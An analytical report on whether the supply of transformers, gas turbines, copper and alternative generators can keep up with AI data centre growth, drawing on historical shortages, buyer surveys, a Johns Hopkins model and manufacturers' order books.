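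The car chip shortage began in the spring of 2020, when carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled their chip orders. Chip factories sold the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When car sales recovered a few months later, carmakers had to wait behind those customers. Paying more could not end the shortage, because the factories were already full and would need more than a year to add equipment. Most of the missing chips were old designs that earned manufacturers little, so few wanted to build new lines for them. Carmakers also can't swap one chip for another without redesigning and retesting the part that contains it. Brokers offered leftover chips at many times the usual price, but there were too few to keep assembly lines running.

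Some companies coped better. Tesla rewrote its software to work with the chips it could get. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had asked suppliers to hold several months' stock, and it kept its factories running for months after rivals had stopped theirs. It still had to cut production that autumn. World vehicle output returned to its 2019 level in 2023.

This case shows why being able to outbid other buyers may not be enough for AI companies. Buyers will pay more for a part that makes up a small share of their total costs, but they still need a supplier who has the part and is free to sell it. For AI, the car industry's experience is therefore a better guide to custom-built transformers than to metals. The carmakers made the mistake of giving up their place in the queue, which data centre companies can avoid by ordering early.

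### Silver in place of copper

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, overcame a more severe shortage. Its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium with huge electromagnets, whose windings needed thousands of tonnes of metal. Copper was the normal choice, but the army needed it for shells and other equipment.

In 1942 the project's managers asked the Treasury for silver instead. The Treasury lent them about 13,300 tonnes from its reserves, worth some $300 million at the time, more than 80 times the price of the same weight of copper. Manufacturers made it into conductors, guards watched the scraps, and the government had returned the last of it by 1970 with almost no losses. Silver conducts slightly better than copper, and using it meant the project didn't have to wait for copper.

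This worked because the silver was already in vaults and the borrower had government backing. It would not work for AI, because at 27 to 50 tonnes per megawatt, 13,300 tonnes is enough for only 0.3 to 0.5 GW of data centres, while AI may add 24 GW in 2026 alone. The world mines only about 25,000 tonnes of silver a year. The episode is evidence that a determined buyer may find a substitute nobody would consider at normal prices, but an industry needs substitutes that exist in large quantities, such as aluminium, small gas engines and batteries.

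### Comparing the cases

The table counts supply as having caught up when prices, or waiting times, began a lasting fall.

| Case | Growth in demand | Price rise | Time for supply to catch up | Did the using industry slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's copper and steel, 2003–2011 | 16% a year for copper, almost 20% for steel | Copper more than fivefold | About 8 years | Not visibly |
| Polysilicon, 2004–2008 | Over 50% a year (solar panels) | Fivefold on contract, nearly twentyfold for immediate delivery | About 4 years | No, but panels stopped getting cheaper |
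| Gas turbines in the US, 1999–2002 | About 80% a year (new gas plants) | Tens of per cent, with waits of several years | About 3 years, helped by cancellations | No, until it had built too much |
| Lithium, 2021–2022 | About 55% a year (electric cars, 2020–2024) | Nearly twelvefold | About 2 years | Sales kept growing, but more slowly, perhaps partly because of lithium |
| Car chips, 2021 | A sudden recovery from a slump | Many times the usual price from brokers | About 2 years | Yes, by 8 to 11 million vehicles in 2021 |
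| Copper for the Manhattan Project, 1942 | One very large wartime order | None, as the government allocated copper | The project did not wait | No, it used silver |

Supply took longest to catch up with demand where it depended on new mines. Factories and reopened mines caught up in two to four years. The size of a price rise did not reliably show how badly a shortage hurt the industries that bought the product. Solar and electric car companies kept growing when open-market prices for their materials rose tenfold or more, but carmakers lost output because they couldn't get parts that cost almost nothing.

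Six cases are too few to support a rule, and people remember most of them because the industry succeeded. An industry stifled early by a shortage would never have produced a boom to study, so the list probably makes shortages look easier to survive than they are. Each of these industries was also short of one main thing at a time, whereas AI companies need memory chips, transformers, turbines and electricians at once. Solving one shortage helps them only until the next one limits growth.

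The largest difference between AI's growth and the metals boom is speed. At the current rate, AI's power needs would grow 3.2-fold during a two-year wait, a serious delay that buyers could shorten by ordering ahead. During an eight-year wait, growth of 1.8-fold a year would take AI from 30 GW to about 3,300 GW, close to the average output of all the world's power plants today. If AI ever needs new copper mines on the scale that China did, its growth will have to slow before most of them open, unless other users give up their copper much faster than they did in the 2000s.

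## Surveys and models of transformer supply

Transformers, unlike copper, already have a years-long waiting list. Estimates of the shortage come from surveys of buyers and a model of the metals in transformers. The surveys suggest that the American shortage will ease by 2030, whereas the model suggests that it will barely have started by then.

### How a large transformer works

Transformers change the voltage of alternating current. A power line loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. Power companies therefore use transformers to raise the voltage at the power plant and lower it again near their customers.

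A simple transformer has two copper coils around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil keeps reversing the core's magnetic field, which drives a current in the second. If the first coil has 1,000 turns and the second has 100, the voltage falls to a tenth. The largest transformers weigh up to 400 tons and are about the size of a two-storey house, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026).

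To build a transformer, workers stack thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel into a core. The crystals in this steel line up so that it magnetises easily in one direction, which reduces waste heat. Skilled winders make the coils from paper-wrapped copper, largely by hand. The factory dries the assembly in an oven, because moisture weakens the paper, then seals it in a tank of oil and tests it with voltage surges that imitate lightning.

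*Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) reports that factories make only about 1.3 large transformers per design, so they get few of the savings of mass production. Manufacturers told the energy research group RMI that a lack of technical workers was one of the largest obstacles to expansion (*Solving the Gridlock*). Delivery is also difficult because the US has only about ten railcars that can carry the heaviest units.

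Core steel is another bottleneck. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer, and its chief executive told S&P Global (2021) that the mill's previous owner had been ready to close it. Alimento (2026) argues in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* that the US also needs more modern grades of this steel.

### How many an AI site needs

Engineers rate transformers in gigavolt-amperes (GVA) or megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data centre are close to gigawatts and megawatts. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, allows 1.25 GVA of transformers inside the data centre for each gigawatt it uses, which leaves a margin for spares. At that ratio, a 1 GW data centre would need 500 transformers inside it if each were rated at 2.5 MVA.

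The site's substation also needs large power transformers. Eight 160 MVA units, or fewer larger ones, would be enough with the same 25% margin. A new power plant needs generator step-up transformers, which raise its output to the voltage of the grid. Yao and Dvorkin allow 1.1 GVA of these per gigawatt of generation, plus 2.25 GVA for transmission and 2.32 GVA for local distribution. In their model, a gigawatt of data centre with a gigawatt of new generation therefore needs 6.9 GVA of transformers. A real site would usually need less, since it can bypass most of the local network.

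### What buyers report

The most widely quoted waiting times come from a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports the survey's averages for the second quarter of 2025 as 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers. The survey covers orders by utilities and developers, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

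Waits for transformers grew most in the early 2020s. NIAC, a US government advisory council, put them at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024 (*Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers*, 2024). Figures from 2026 are less systematic. PwC analysts told reporters that high-capacity units could take up to four years (pv magazine, 2026), and Alimento found that some utilities order five years ahead. Both figures describe the longest waits, so they don't show that the average has risen. The law firm Foley & Lardner was still quoting Wood Mackenzie's 2025 averages in 2026.

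Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from smaller manufacturers, told POWER that there is no shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months, counted from when the customer approves the initial drawings. Tarver has an obvious interest in saying so. But he also blames utilities for buying only from approved suppliers, which would make them wait longer than less selective buyers.

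Wood Mackenzie also estimated that American supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand for power transformers and 10% short for distribution transformers, the smaller units that serve streets and buildings. If factories deliver 70 of every 100 power transformers that buyers want, the missing 30 equal about 22 weeks of output, so the wait should grow by about that much each year. But the average wait rose by only about 8 weeks between the 2024 and 2025 readings. Some of the 30% was probably demand from buyers who postponed their projects and never ordered.

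### How much supply has grown since 2019

Wood Mackenzie's figures give a rough idea of how supply has responded to higher prices. Demand for power transformers rose 119% between 2019 and 2025. If supply matched demand in 2019 and was 30% short in 2025, supply grew by 53% (0.7 × 2.19 = 1.53). The table repeats this calculation for generator transformers, using the 47% deficit reported in EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*.

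| | Power transformers | Generator step-up transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in demand | 119% | 274% |
| Deficit in 2025 | 30% | 47% |
| Implied rise in supply | 53% | 98% |
| Implied growth in supply per year | 7% | 12% |
| Rise in price | 77% | 45% |
| Rise in price after about 25% inflation | 42% | 16% |
| Implied supply elasticity | 1.2 | 4.6 |

The supply elasticity of 1.2 for transformers is above the range of 0.2 to 0.9 for copper over five years or more, which is consistent with factories being easier to expand than mines. But both transformer elasticities are too high, especially the one for generator transformers, because they don't account for longer waits. The price of generator transformers rose less than that of other power transformers, even though demand for them grew more.

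The growth rates are more useful. Both are far below the 80% a year that AI's power needs have been growing, and both may still be too high. Alimento writes that American transformer imports and prices both doubled from 2019 to 2025. If the import figure is in dollars, the US imported about the same number of transformers in 2025 as in 2019, at twice the price.

Manufacturers now have a good reason to expand. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that their profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled.

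### The Johns Hopkins model

Yao and Dvorkin asked whether the US could get enough metal for the equipment its grid will need by 2030. Their study covered transformers, electric car chargers, the backup power systems in data centres, and the converters and inverters that connect wind farms, solar farms and batteries to the grid.

They first estimated demand by multiplying forecasts of new power plants, data centres and car chargers by the equipment each one needs, then adding replacements for old equipment, using statistics on how long each type lasts. Electricity demand grows 1.8% a year in their moderate scenario and 2.8% in their high-growth scenario. In the high-growth scenario, developers also finish every data centre now under construction or in advanced planning, plus 30% of those in early planning.

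The study estimates supply by using a database of world trade to calculate how much of each metal reaches makers of electrical machinery for the US. It assigns 4.6% of that metal to grid equipment, based on that equipment's past share of the industry. The model then allocates the metal to as many complete sets of equipment as possible, with every type in proportion, and gives any remaining metal to grid transformers before power plants and data centres.

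The model projects no shortage in 2025 or 2026. In 2027, 7% of demand for all equipment goes unmet in the moderate scenario and 11% in the high-growth one. The table gives the results for 2030.

| Scenario | Shortfall in all equipment | Shortfall in grid transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth | 16% | None |
| High growth | 28.5% | 14.5% |
| High growth, with 70% less metal from less reliable trading partners | 36% | 25% |
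| High growth, with 10% fewer transformers needed | 22% | 5% |

The last row assumes that utilities use sensors to run existing transformers harder when the weather is cool enough.

*JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) understates the shortage of equipment other than transformers. It gives a figure of 30%, but that figure includes transformers. Without them, the shortfall in the high-growth scenario is 78%. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin said that transformer shortages were likely by 2030 even without the fastest growth in demand. In the moderate scenario, the only transformers in short supply are the smaller ones inside data centres, which are 40% short.

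Copper causes the first shortages in the model, and this is its least convincing result. Yao and Dvorkin assume that grid equipment keeps roughly its past share of the metal, so manufacturers can't outbid anyone for more. By their figures, the 632 GVA of transformers that the US could build in 2030 would contain about 42,000 tonnes of copper. That is less than 0.2% of what the world uses in a year, and about as much as one gigawatt of data centres contains. A transformer maker that needed more copper could buy it on the open market. (The paper also puts the copper available for all this equipment in 2030 at only 9,200 tonnes, which is too little for those transformers. One of the figures must be wrong or must measure something different.)

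In other ways the model is too optimistic. It has no limits on factories or skilled workers, and it treats all steel alike, although only a few mills can make core steel. Demand in the moderate scenario rises from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, and modeled supply meets 93% of it, so output grows by 84% in one year. Real supply has grown at roughly a tenth of that rate. If demand does jump in 2027, factory capacity will run short long before copper does.

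The study also shows no shortage in 2025, when real buyers were already waiting more than two years, which points the same way. Yao and Dvorkin acknowledge that factory limits could worsen shortages and that prices and substitution could change the results, and they present their figures as scenarios, not forecasts. The study is stronger evidence of a large rise in US demand for grid equipment than of metal as the cause of a shortage.

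### New factories and substitutes

In 2025, by contrast, Wood Mackenzie forecast that the deficit in power transformers would shrink from 30% to 5% by 2030, and that in generator transformers from 47% to 14%, as manufacturers expand. POWER counted nearly $2 billion of commitments to North American factories since 2023. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) describes another, in Mississippi, that Hitachi Energy has since announced.

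| Project | Cost | Product | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama (expansion) | Not given | 30% more American output | 2026 |
| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | $150 million | Large power transformers | Early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | Three-phase transformers | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | $457 million | Large power transformers | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Mississippi | $528 million | Units of 10 to 160 MVA | 2029 |

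These commitments total about $2.5 billion, a fifth of the cost of a single gigawatt site excluding most of its chips. AI companies could easily pay for more factories, but one they financed today would probably not open before 2029. It would also have to compete with the other new factories for winders and core steel.

The smaller transformers inside data centres may stay scarce for longer. Wood Mackenzie expected the shortage of three-phase pad-mount transformers, ground-level units that serve large buildings, to get worse by 2030, partly because of demand from data centres.

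Imports can grow sooner than new American factories can open. Wood Mackenzie's Ben Boucher estimated that imports made up about 80% of American power transformer supply in 2025, according to Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?*. Manufacturers in South Korea and other Asian countries can therefore relieve the American shortage, though other countries want their output too. But *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reported in September that new American restrictions on foreign power equipment could disrupt a trade worth more than $22 billion since the start of 2025.

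Standard designs would let factories make the same transformer repeatedly and let one buyer use a unit that another had cancelled. American utilities currently use over 80,000 types of distribution transformer, so there is plenty of room to simplify. Data centre companies are well placed to adopt standard designs first because they build many similar sites, but each substation still has to match the voltage of the local grid. Refurbished units also have to match the local voltage, and their supply is limited to the usable units that other owners retire. Yao and Dvorkin describe refurbishment as rare.

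Solid-state transformers are a more radical substitute. They use power chips to switch the current thousands of times a second, which allows a much smaller core. The reason is the standard formula for a transformer coil:

voltage ≈ 4.44 × frequency × turns × core area × peak magnetic field

If the other terms stay the same, raising the frequency from the grid's 60 cycles a second to 10,000 would shrink the core area by a factor of about 170. Ordinary core steel would overheat at that frequency, so designers use other magnetic materials, which avoids the steel bottleneck. Most of these high-frequency devices handle a few megawatts at medium voltage. They could replace many of the small transformers inside a data centre, but the site would still need large ones to connect to a high-voltage line.

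### Who has to wait

A 128-week wait need not delay an AI site if the developer orders transformers six months before construction starts, because a data centre takes about two years to build. Energy Central's *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* reports that some developers pay heavy premiums to reserve factory slots before they have a project to use them. Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium", and doubts that small utilities can compete with data centre companies. His model instead assumes that transformers go to the grid first and data centres last, which partly explains its large shortfalls for data centres.

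Developers can't always solve the problem by spending more. *Short circuit* (Bazilian and Baker, 2026) describes two finished data centres in Silicon Valley that could not start operating because the equipment to supply them with electricity was unavailable. A developer can buy transformers for its own site years ahead and still depend on a utility that ordered late.

How long AI companies can keep outbidding others depends on their share of the market. The table assumes that half of the AI capacity added worldwide is in the US and that AI's power needs keep growing 1.8-fold a year. It also assumes that supply starts at 254 GVA in 2026 and grows 10% a year. The starting value is the model's figure for all grid equipment, most of which is transformers. The lower share counts only the transformers inside data centres, while the upper share uses the full 6.9 GVA per gigawatt.

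| Year | American AI capacity added | Equipment supply | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 GW | 254 GVA | 6 to 33% |
| 2027 | 22 GW | 279 GVA | 10 to 53% |
| 2028 | 39 GW | 307 GVA | 16 to 88% |
| 2029 | 70 GW | 338 GVA | 26 to 143% |

In 2026 and 2027, AI companies can get the equipment they need mostly by outbidding other buyers, such as housing developers, wind farms and small utilities. Sites that use existing power plants will be the easiest to supply because they need much less new equipment. By 2028 or 2029, outbidding would no longer be enough for sites that need new power plants and lines, because many of the remaining orders would be replacements for failing transformers, which utilities can't postpone for long without blackouts. AI growth would then depend on supply growing much faster than 10% a year, and a new factory would help by 2029 only if a company commits to it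 about now.

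## Order books for gas turbines and other generators

A data centre that generates its own electricity avoids the wait for a grid connection, but its owner has to get generators, and the biggest maker of gas turbines is now taking reservations for 2031. Other kinds of generator arrive sooner, but most cost more to buy or run, and their manufacturers produce little generating capacity compared with what AI companies want.

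### Heavy turbines and their blades

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and lets the hot mixture expand through rows of blades, turning a shaft that drives a generator. The largest models, known as heavy-duty turbines, produce nearly 600 MW each. Combined-cycle plants, which reuse the hot exhaust, convert over 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

Most heavy turbines come from Siemens Energy of Germany, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan and GE Vernova, which General Electric spun off in 2024. A new model takes years of testing and can cost billions of dollars to develop, and banks are reluctant to finance a power plant around a machine without a long operating record. Unlike a newcomer, the established makers also earn steady income from maintaining turbines they have already sold, which helped them survive the slump after the last boom.

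The shortage is giving smaller makers a chance. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of turbines ordered in the US, according to a headline from the Russian technology site ServerNews.

The hardest parts to make in larger numbers are the blades and vanes just behind the flame. Vanes are fixed blades that steer the gas onto the moving ones. The gas reaches about 1,600°C, which is above the melting point of the nickel alloy in these parts, and the spinning pulls each moving blade outwards with a force more than 10,000 times its weight. The blades withstand the heat because cooling air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating covers the outside.

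To cast a blade, a foundry makes a ceramic core in the shape of the air channels, surrounds it with wax in the shape of the blade, and coats the wax with more ceramic to form a mould. Workers melt out the wax and pour in the alloy under vacuum. They then cool the mould slowly from one end, so that the metal forms either crystals that line up along the blade or a single crystal, which resists stretching better. They dissolve the core, drill tiny cooling holes and inspect the result. A flaw at any stage can mean the blade has to be scrapped.

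Only a handful of foundries can cast turbine blades at scale, led by the American companies Howmet and Precision Castparts, and they also supply jet engine makers, which have long order books too. A turbine maker has to test castings from a new foundry for months or years before using them in a machine worth over $100 million. Existing power plants compete for the same castings because they need new blades every few years. GE Vernova can install machine tools in its own factories quickly, but it still depends on how fast its suppliers expand. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors in *GE Vernova Inc ($GEV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the supply chain was keeping pace.

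### How long the queue is

GE Vernova's order book nearly doubled in a year. Utility Dive reported at the time that the company had 62 GW of turbines under contract in September 2025 and expected to approach 70 GW by December. GE Vernova ended the year with 83 GW instead, and had 116 GW by the middle of 2026. GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 GW at the end of September and expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year.

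The table compares the three makers. The energy writer Jaffe (2026) gives the mid-2026 figures for Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. Their output figures come from plans they announced in 2025.

| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog, end of 2025 | 83 GW | – | – |
| Backlog, mid-2026 | 116 GW | 69 GW | 35 GW (large turbines only) |
| Autumn 2026 update | 122 GW | Record order book in euros | – |
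| Yearly output | About 17 GW, rising to 20 GW | 17 to 22 GW | – |
| Planned output | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | About 30 GW by around 2030 | Double that of 2025 |
| Delivery of a new order | 2031 | About 2029 or 2030, by the waiting-time formula | – |

GE Vernova started 2026 with 83 GW under contract and signed another 52 GW in nine months, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Since 122 GW remained at the end of September, the company must have shipped about 13 GW, a rate of 17 GW a year. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reported that it aimed to reach 20 GW a year by the third quarter.

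The mid-2026 backlog of 116 GW would take 5.8 years to fill at 20 GW a year, or 4.8 years at 24 GW a year. A better estimate allows output to rise on schedule. The next table gives that estimate for the 122 GW under contract in September, with output in 2027 and 2029 set halfway between the company's targets.

| Period | Output | Left to deliver at the end |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2026 | 5 GW | 117 GW |
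| 2027 | 22 GW | 95 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 71 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 44 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 14 GW |

The last 14 GW would leave the factory by about June 2031, so a new buyer would wait a little under five years. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) described reservations for 2031 in July, which matches this estimate. The match suggests that the company's quoted delivery dates assume its expansion will succeed. If output stayed at 17 GW a year, the queue would last seven years.

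People quote waits of three to seven years, partly because some count only firm orders while others include reservations. GE Vernova's firm orders alone were 53 GW in mid-2026, about three years of current output. Siemens Energy's queue also appears shorter than GE Vernova's, and small turbines arrive sooner than large ones. Some people count the time until the turbine arrives, and others the time until the power plant runs. A combined-cycle plant takes two to three years to build, although the owner can do much of the work while waiting for the turbine.

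### Firm orders and reservations

Slot reservations, which customers pay for before they buy a turbine, now make up more than half of GE Vernova's book:

| Date | Firm orders | Slot reservations | Share reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 29 GW | 21 GW | 42% |
| September 2025 | 33 GW | 29 GW | 47% |
| June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 54% |

Customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter of 2026. But giving up a reservation costs a customer far less than giving up a half-built machine, so the reservations, which are the newer part of the order book, are also the part most likely to shrink if AI companies cut their plans.

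Some claims on future output are even weaker. In October 2026, Venture Global, an American exporter of liquefied natural gas, signed agreements for up to 16 power units totalling 11.5 GW. According to Enerdata's *Venture Global signs deal for 11.5 GW of gas-fired power units* (2026), the agreements let the company make reservations later. A tally of turbine demand that includes the 11.5 GW therefore counts capacity that the company had not yet reserved when it signed.

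The number of turbines going to data centres is also uncertain. In May 2025, about a third of GE Vernova's reservations, or 7 GW, were linked to data centres. The head of its gas business called data centres "one of the smaller slivers" of demand in Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025). By autumn 2026, data centre operators made up 20% of the company's roughly 100 gas customers, according to ServerNews.

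That 20% is a share of customers, and data centre operators' share of the gigawatts could be quite different. If it were also 20%, they would have claims on about 24 GW, or roughly 5 GW a year until 2031. But many utilities are buying turbines because data centres are moving into their area, and those orders count as utility demand. If they are included, AI's share of turbine demand is probably higher than 20%.

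Order books also don't show which orders are duplicates, such as one developer reserving turbines from two makers for the same site, or two developers each reserving one hoping to supply the same data centre. If a fifth of GE Vernova's 122 GW were duplicates or speculation, the queue would end in autumn 2030 instead of mid-2031. Even that large an error would make a fairly small difference, because GE Vernova would be making 30 GW a year by then.

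GE Vernova's new contracts have already slowed, as Martucci (2026) noted in October in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*. The company signed 20 GW in the second quarter. In the third, its order book grew by only 6 GW, so it signed about 11 GW if it shipped about 5 GW. This could mean that demand is weakening, but buyers may also be less keen to pay now for a turbine that arrives in 2031. The company's forecast of 130 GW by December implies it expects to sign about 13 GW more in the last quarter.

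### Prices have risen faster than output

Wood Mackenzie has forecast that turbines will cost about $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times their 2019 price. Most of the rise is recent, and GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, blames data centres. This is plausible even if they are a minority of buyers, because a few buyers in a hurry can raise the price for everyone when a factory is full. But some of the increase may come from customers buying more small turbines, which cost more per kilowatt than large ones.

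Output is responding much more slowly. GE Vernova aims to raise its output by 50% in four years, from 20 GW in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030. Compared with this year's price rise alone, that implies a supply elasticity of about 1 over four years, but a very low one in the first year. The four-year figure is close to the rough estimate for power transformers and higher than most estimates for copper. But the increase is only planned, and it amounts to about 11% a year, while AI's power needs have been growing 80% a year.

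The manufacturers could probably expand faster if they were willing to take the risk. GE Vernova is fitting about 400 new machine tools into its existing factories instead of building new ones. It returned $5.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026 and agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes high-voltage parts, including the insulated terminals that carry current into a transformer. After its profit margin more than doubled in a year, Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion of additional share buybacks in November, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

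The turbine makers have the money to expand faster, but they have more to lose from building too much capacity than from keeping customers waiting. They did build too much before, and were left with empty factories after 2002. A new turbine factory would open near the end of the decade and then need customers for decades, whereas buying a supplier makes sense for GE Vernova whether or not the boom lasts.

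High turbine prices do little to discourage AI companies. At $600 per kilowatt, the turbines for a 1 GW site cost $600 million, and a complete combined-cycle plant costs perhaps $2.4 billion, a small fraction of what the data centre costs with its chips. As with transformers, getting an earlier place in the queue is harder than paying for the equipment.

### Faster generators

Developers who can't wait have several alternatives. The prices, delivery times and output figures below are approximate because manufacturers quote them for different equipment and the market is changing quickly.

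**Aeroderivative turbines** are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Most produce 30 to 60 MW, and they arrive largely assembled, so a crew can install one within months. Delivery takes about 18 months to three years. Customers ordered 61 from GE Vernova in the second quarter of 2026, or 2 to 3 GW at 30 to 50 MW each. GE Vernova includes these orders in its contract totals, so they don't add to the output figures above. Aeroderivative turbines need the same kind of cast blades as heavy turbines, and airlines compete for some of the same parts.

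The shortage has attracted unusual suppliers. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, sold 1.2 GW of turbines to the data centre developer Crusoe for $1.25 billion in December 2025, before it had delivered any.

On their own, these small turbines turn about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with 60% for a combined-cycle plant, so they burn 1.5 times as much gas for the same output. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units (about its usual American price), the extra fuel costs around $11 per megawatt-hour, or $100 million a year for a 1 GW site running continuously. Leaving a finished 1 GW data centre idle costs about $1.3 billion a year, so starting one year earlier saves enough to cover 13 years of extra fuel. Air pollution permits may be a greater obstacle than fuel costs, particularly near towns.

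**Piston engines** work like those in ships and lorries but burn natural gas. Caterpillar, Finland's Wärtsilä and Austria's Jenbacher make models of about 2 to 20 MW, so a 1 GW site needs 50 to 500 of them. They arrive in 15 to 24 months and cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt installed. Large ones are more efficient than aeroderivative turbines, and losing one engine cuts only a small part of the site's power. The drawback is that operators may have to maintain hundreds of machines, each with many moving parts.

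Engine makers use iron and steel castings, which far more companies can supply, and do not depend on the foundries that cast turbine blades. Caterpillar plans to double its output of large engines by 2030, though it also sells them to oil companies, mines and data centres that want diesel backup.

**Fuel cells** make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They produce little local pollution, which makes permits easier to get, and they convert 50 to 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, installed one system for the cloud company Oracle in 55 days. It planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. The cells cost at least $3,000 per kilowatt, and owners have to replace the working parts about every five years.

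**Relocated plants** are existing generators that a developer buys, takes apart and ships. This can take one to two years, less than the wait for a new heavy turbine. The supply is small because most working power plants are still needed where they are. A large European turbine spins at 3,000 revolutions a minute to match a 50-hertz grid, but the 60-hertz American grid requires 3,600. The European machine can't simply run faster, so it suits only a site that stays off the American grid or converts the frequency.

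### The off-grid solar study

Solar panels and batteries need no turbines. In December 2024, Kyle Baranko, Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues from the payments company Stripe and two energy firms published *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, a study of data centres powered mainly by their own solar panels. They simulated sites in the sunny American Southwest with many combinations of panels and batteries. Every design also had gas generators large enough to run the whole site during long spells of bad weather.

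Baranko and colleagues estimated that electricity from off-grid gas turbines would cost $86 per megawatt-hour. Supplying 44% of the energy from solar would raise the cost by about a tenth, and supplying 90% would raise it to $109. They estimated that a site could be running in about two years, and found enough suitable land in the Southwest for more than 1,200 GW of data centres.

Developers can easily afford the premium for solar. An extra $23 per megawatt-hour comes to about $200 million a year for a 1 GW site, so if choosing solar lets a developer start a year earlier, the gain covers the premium for at least six years. Some of the study's prices are out of date, because Congress has shortened the federal tax credit for solar farms, and batteries have become cheaper. Neither change is large enough to make solar cost more than leaving a data centre idle.

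The amount of equipment is a bigger difficulty. A solar panel in the Southwest averages about a quarter of its rated power over day and night. Supplying 90% of a steady 1 GW therefore takes at least 3.6 GW of panels, or about 4.5 GW after allowing for battery losses and surplus power on summer afternoons. At two hectares per megawatt, those panels cover 90 square kilometres, one and a half times the area of Manhattan. The site also needs roughly 15 GWh of batteries to run through the night.

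Solar with full gas backup mainly reduces gas use and pollution, and does little to shorten the queue for generators. The study's designs include this backup, so a 1 GW solar site still needs 1 GW of engines, even though they supply only a tenth of the energy. A developer can order fewer engines only by letting the data centre slow down when the batteries run low. That might be acceptable for training a model, which can pause and resume, but not for answering customers.

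### What the alternatives could add

The next table estimates how much new capacity AI companies could get from each source in a year around 2028. The delivery times and costs summarise those above. The last column is only a rough guide to scale because it depends on assumptions about output and AI's share of it, such as AI companies buying about half of the world's small turbines.

| Source | Delivery | Cost per kilowatt | Main drawback | Possible supply for AI |
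|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative and other small turbines | 18 months to 3 years | $1,000 for the machine, up to $2,000 installed | Burn more gas; share the blade shortage | 4 to 6 GW |
| Piston engines | 15 to 24 months | $1,500 to $2,000 | Maintenance and exhaust | 4 to 8 GW |
| Fuel cells | Under a year | $3,000 or more | Price and replacement parts | 2 to 3 GW |
| Relocated plants | 1 to 2 years | Varies | Very few for sale | 1 to 2 GW |
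| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | Several times the cost of engines | Land, and usually gas backup | 2 to 4 GW |

The solar row assumes that AI companies get between a quarter and a half of the 40 GW of panels the US installs each year, and that their sites can slow down in bad weather.

The first four rows add up to 11 to 19 GW of generators. A site without a grid connection needs spare ones so that it can keep running during repairs. With 25% spare capacity, those generators can support 9 to 15 GW of data centres, and solar brings the total to 11 to 19 GW a year. Heavy turbines would add more. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together make about 40 GW a year, and a fifth of that is 8 GW. (This counts GE Vernova's small turbines twice, but the error is minor.)

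AI companies could therefore power about 19 to 27 GW of new data centres a year from all these sources. That much on-site generation would have covered most of the 24 GW that AI may add this year, but only a quarter to a third of the 78 GW it would add in 2028 if its growth continued at the same rate. The rest would have to come from the grid, including power plants that are now partly idle.

Developers can stretch the supply of generators by using small ones temporarily at each site. A company might run a data centre on piston engines for three years, then truck them to a second site to help it start early. The first data centre would need a grid connection by then.

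Solar has by far the most room to grow, because the world installs around 600 GW of panels a year and Chinese factories could make many more. Supplying 90% of the energy for all 78 GW of new AI capacity in 2028 would take about 350 GW of panels, more than half of a year's installations. No other source in the table could expand to that scale within two years. But AI companies would have to build in sunny places, pay tariffs on imported panels, and either find the backup engines or let their data centres slow down.

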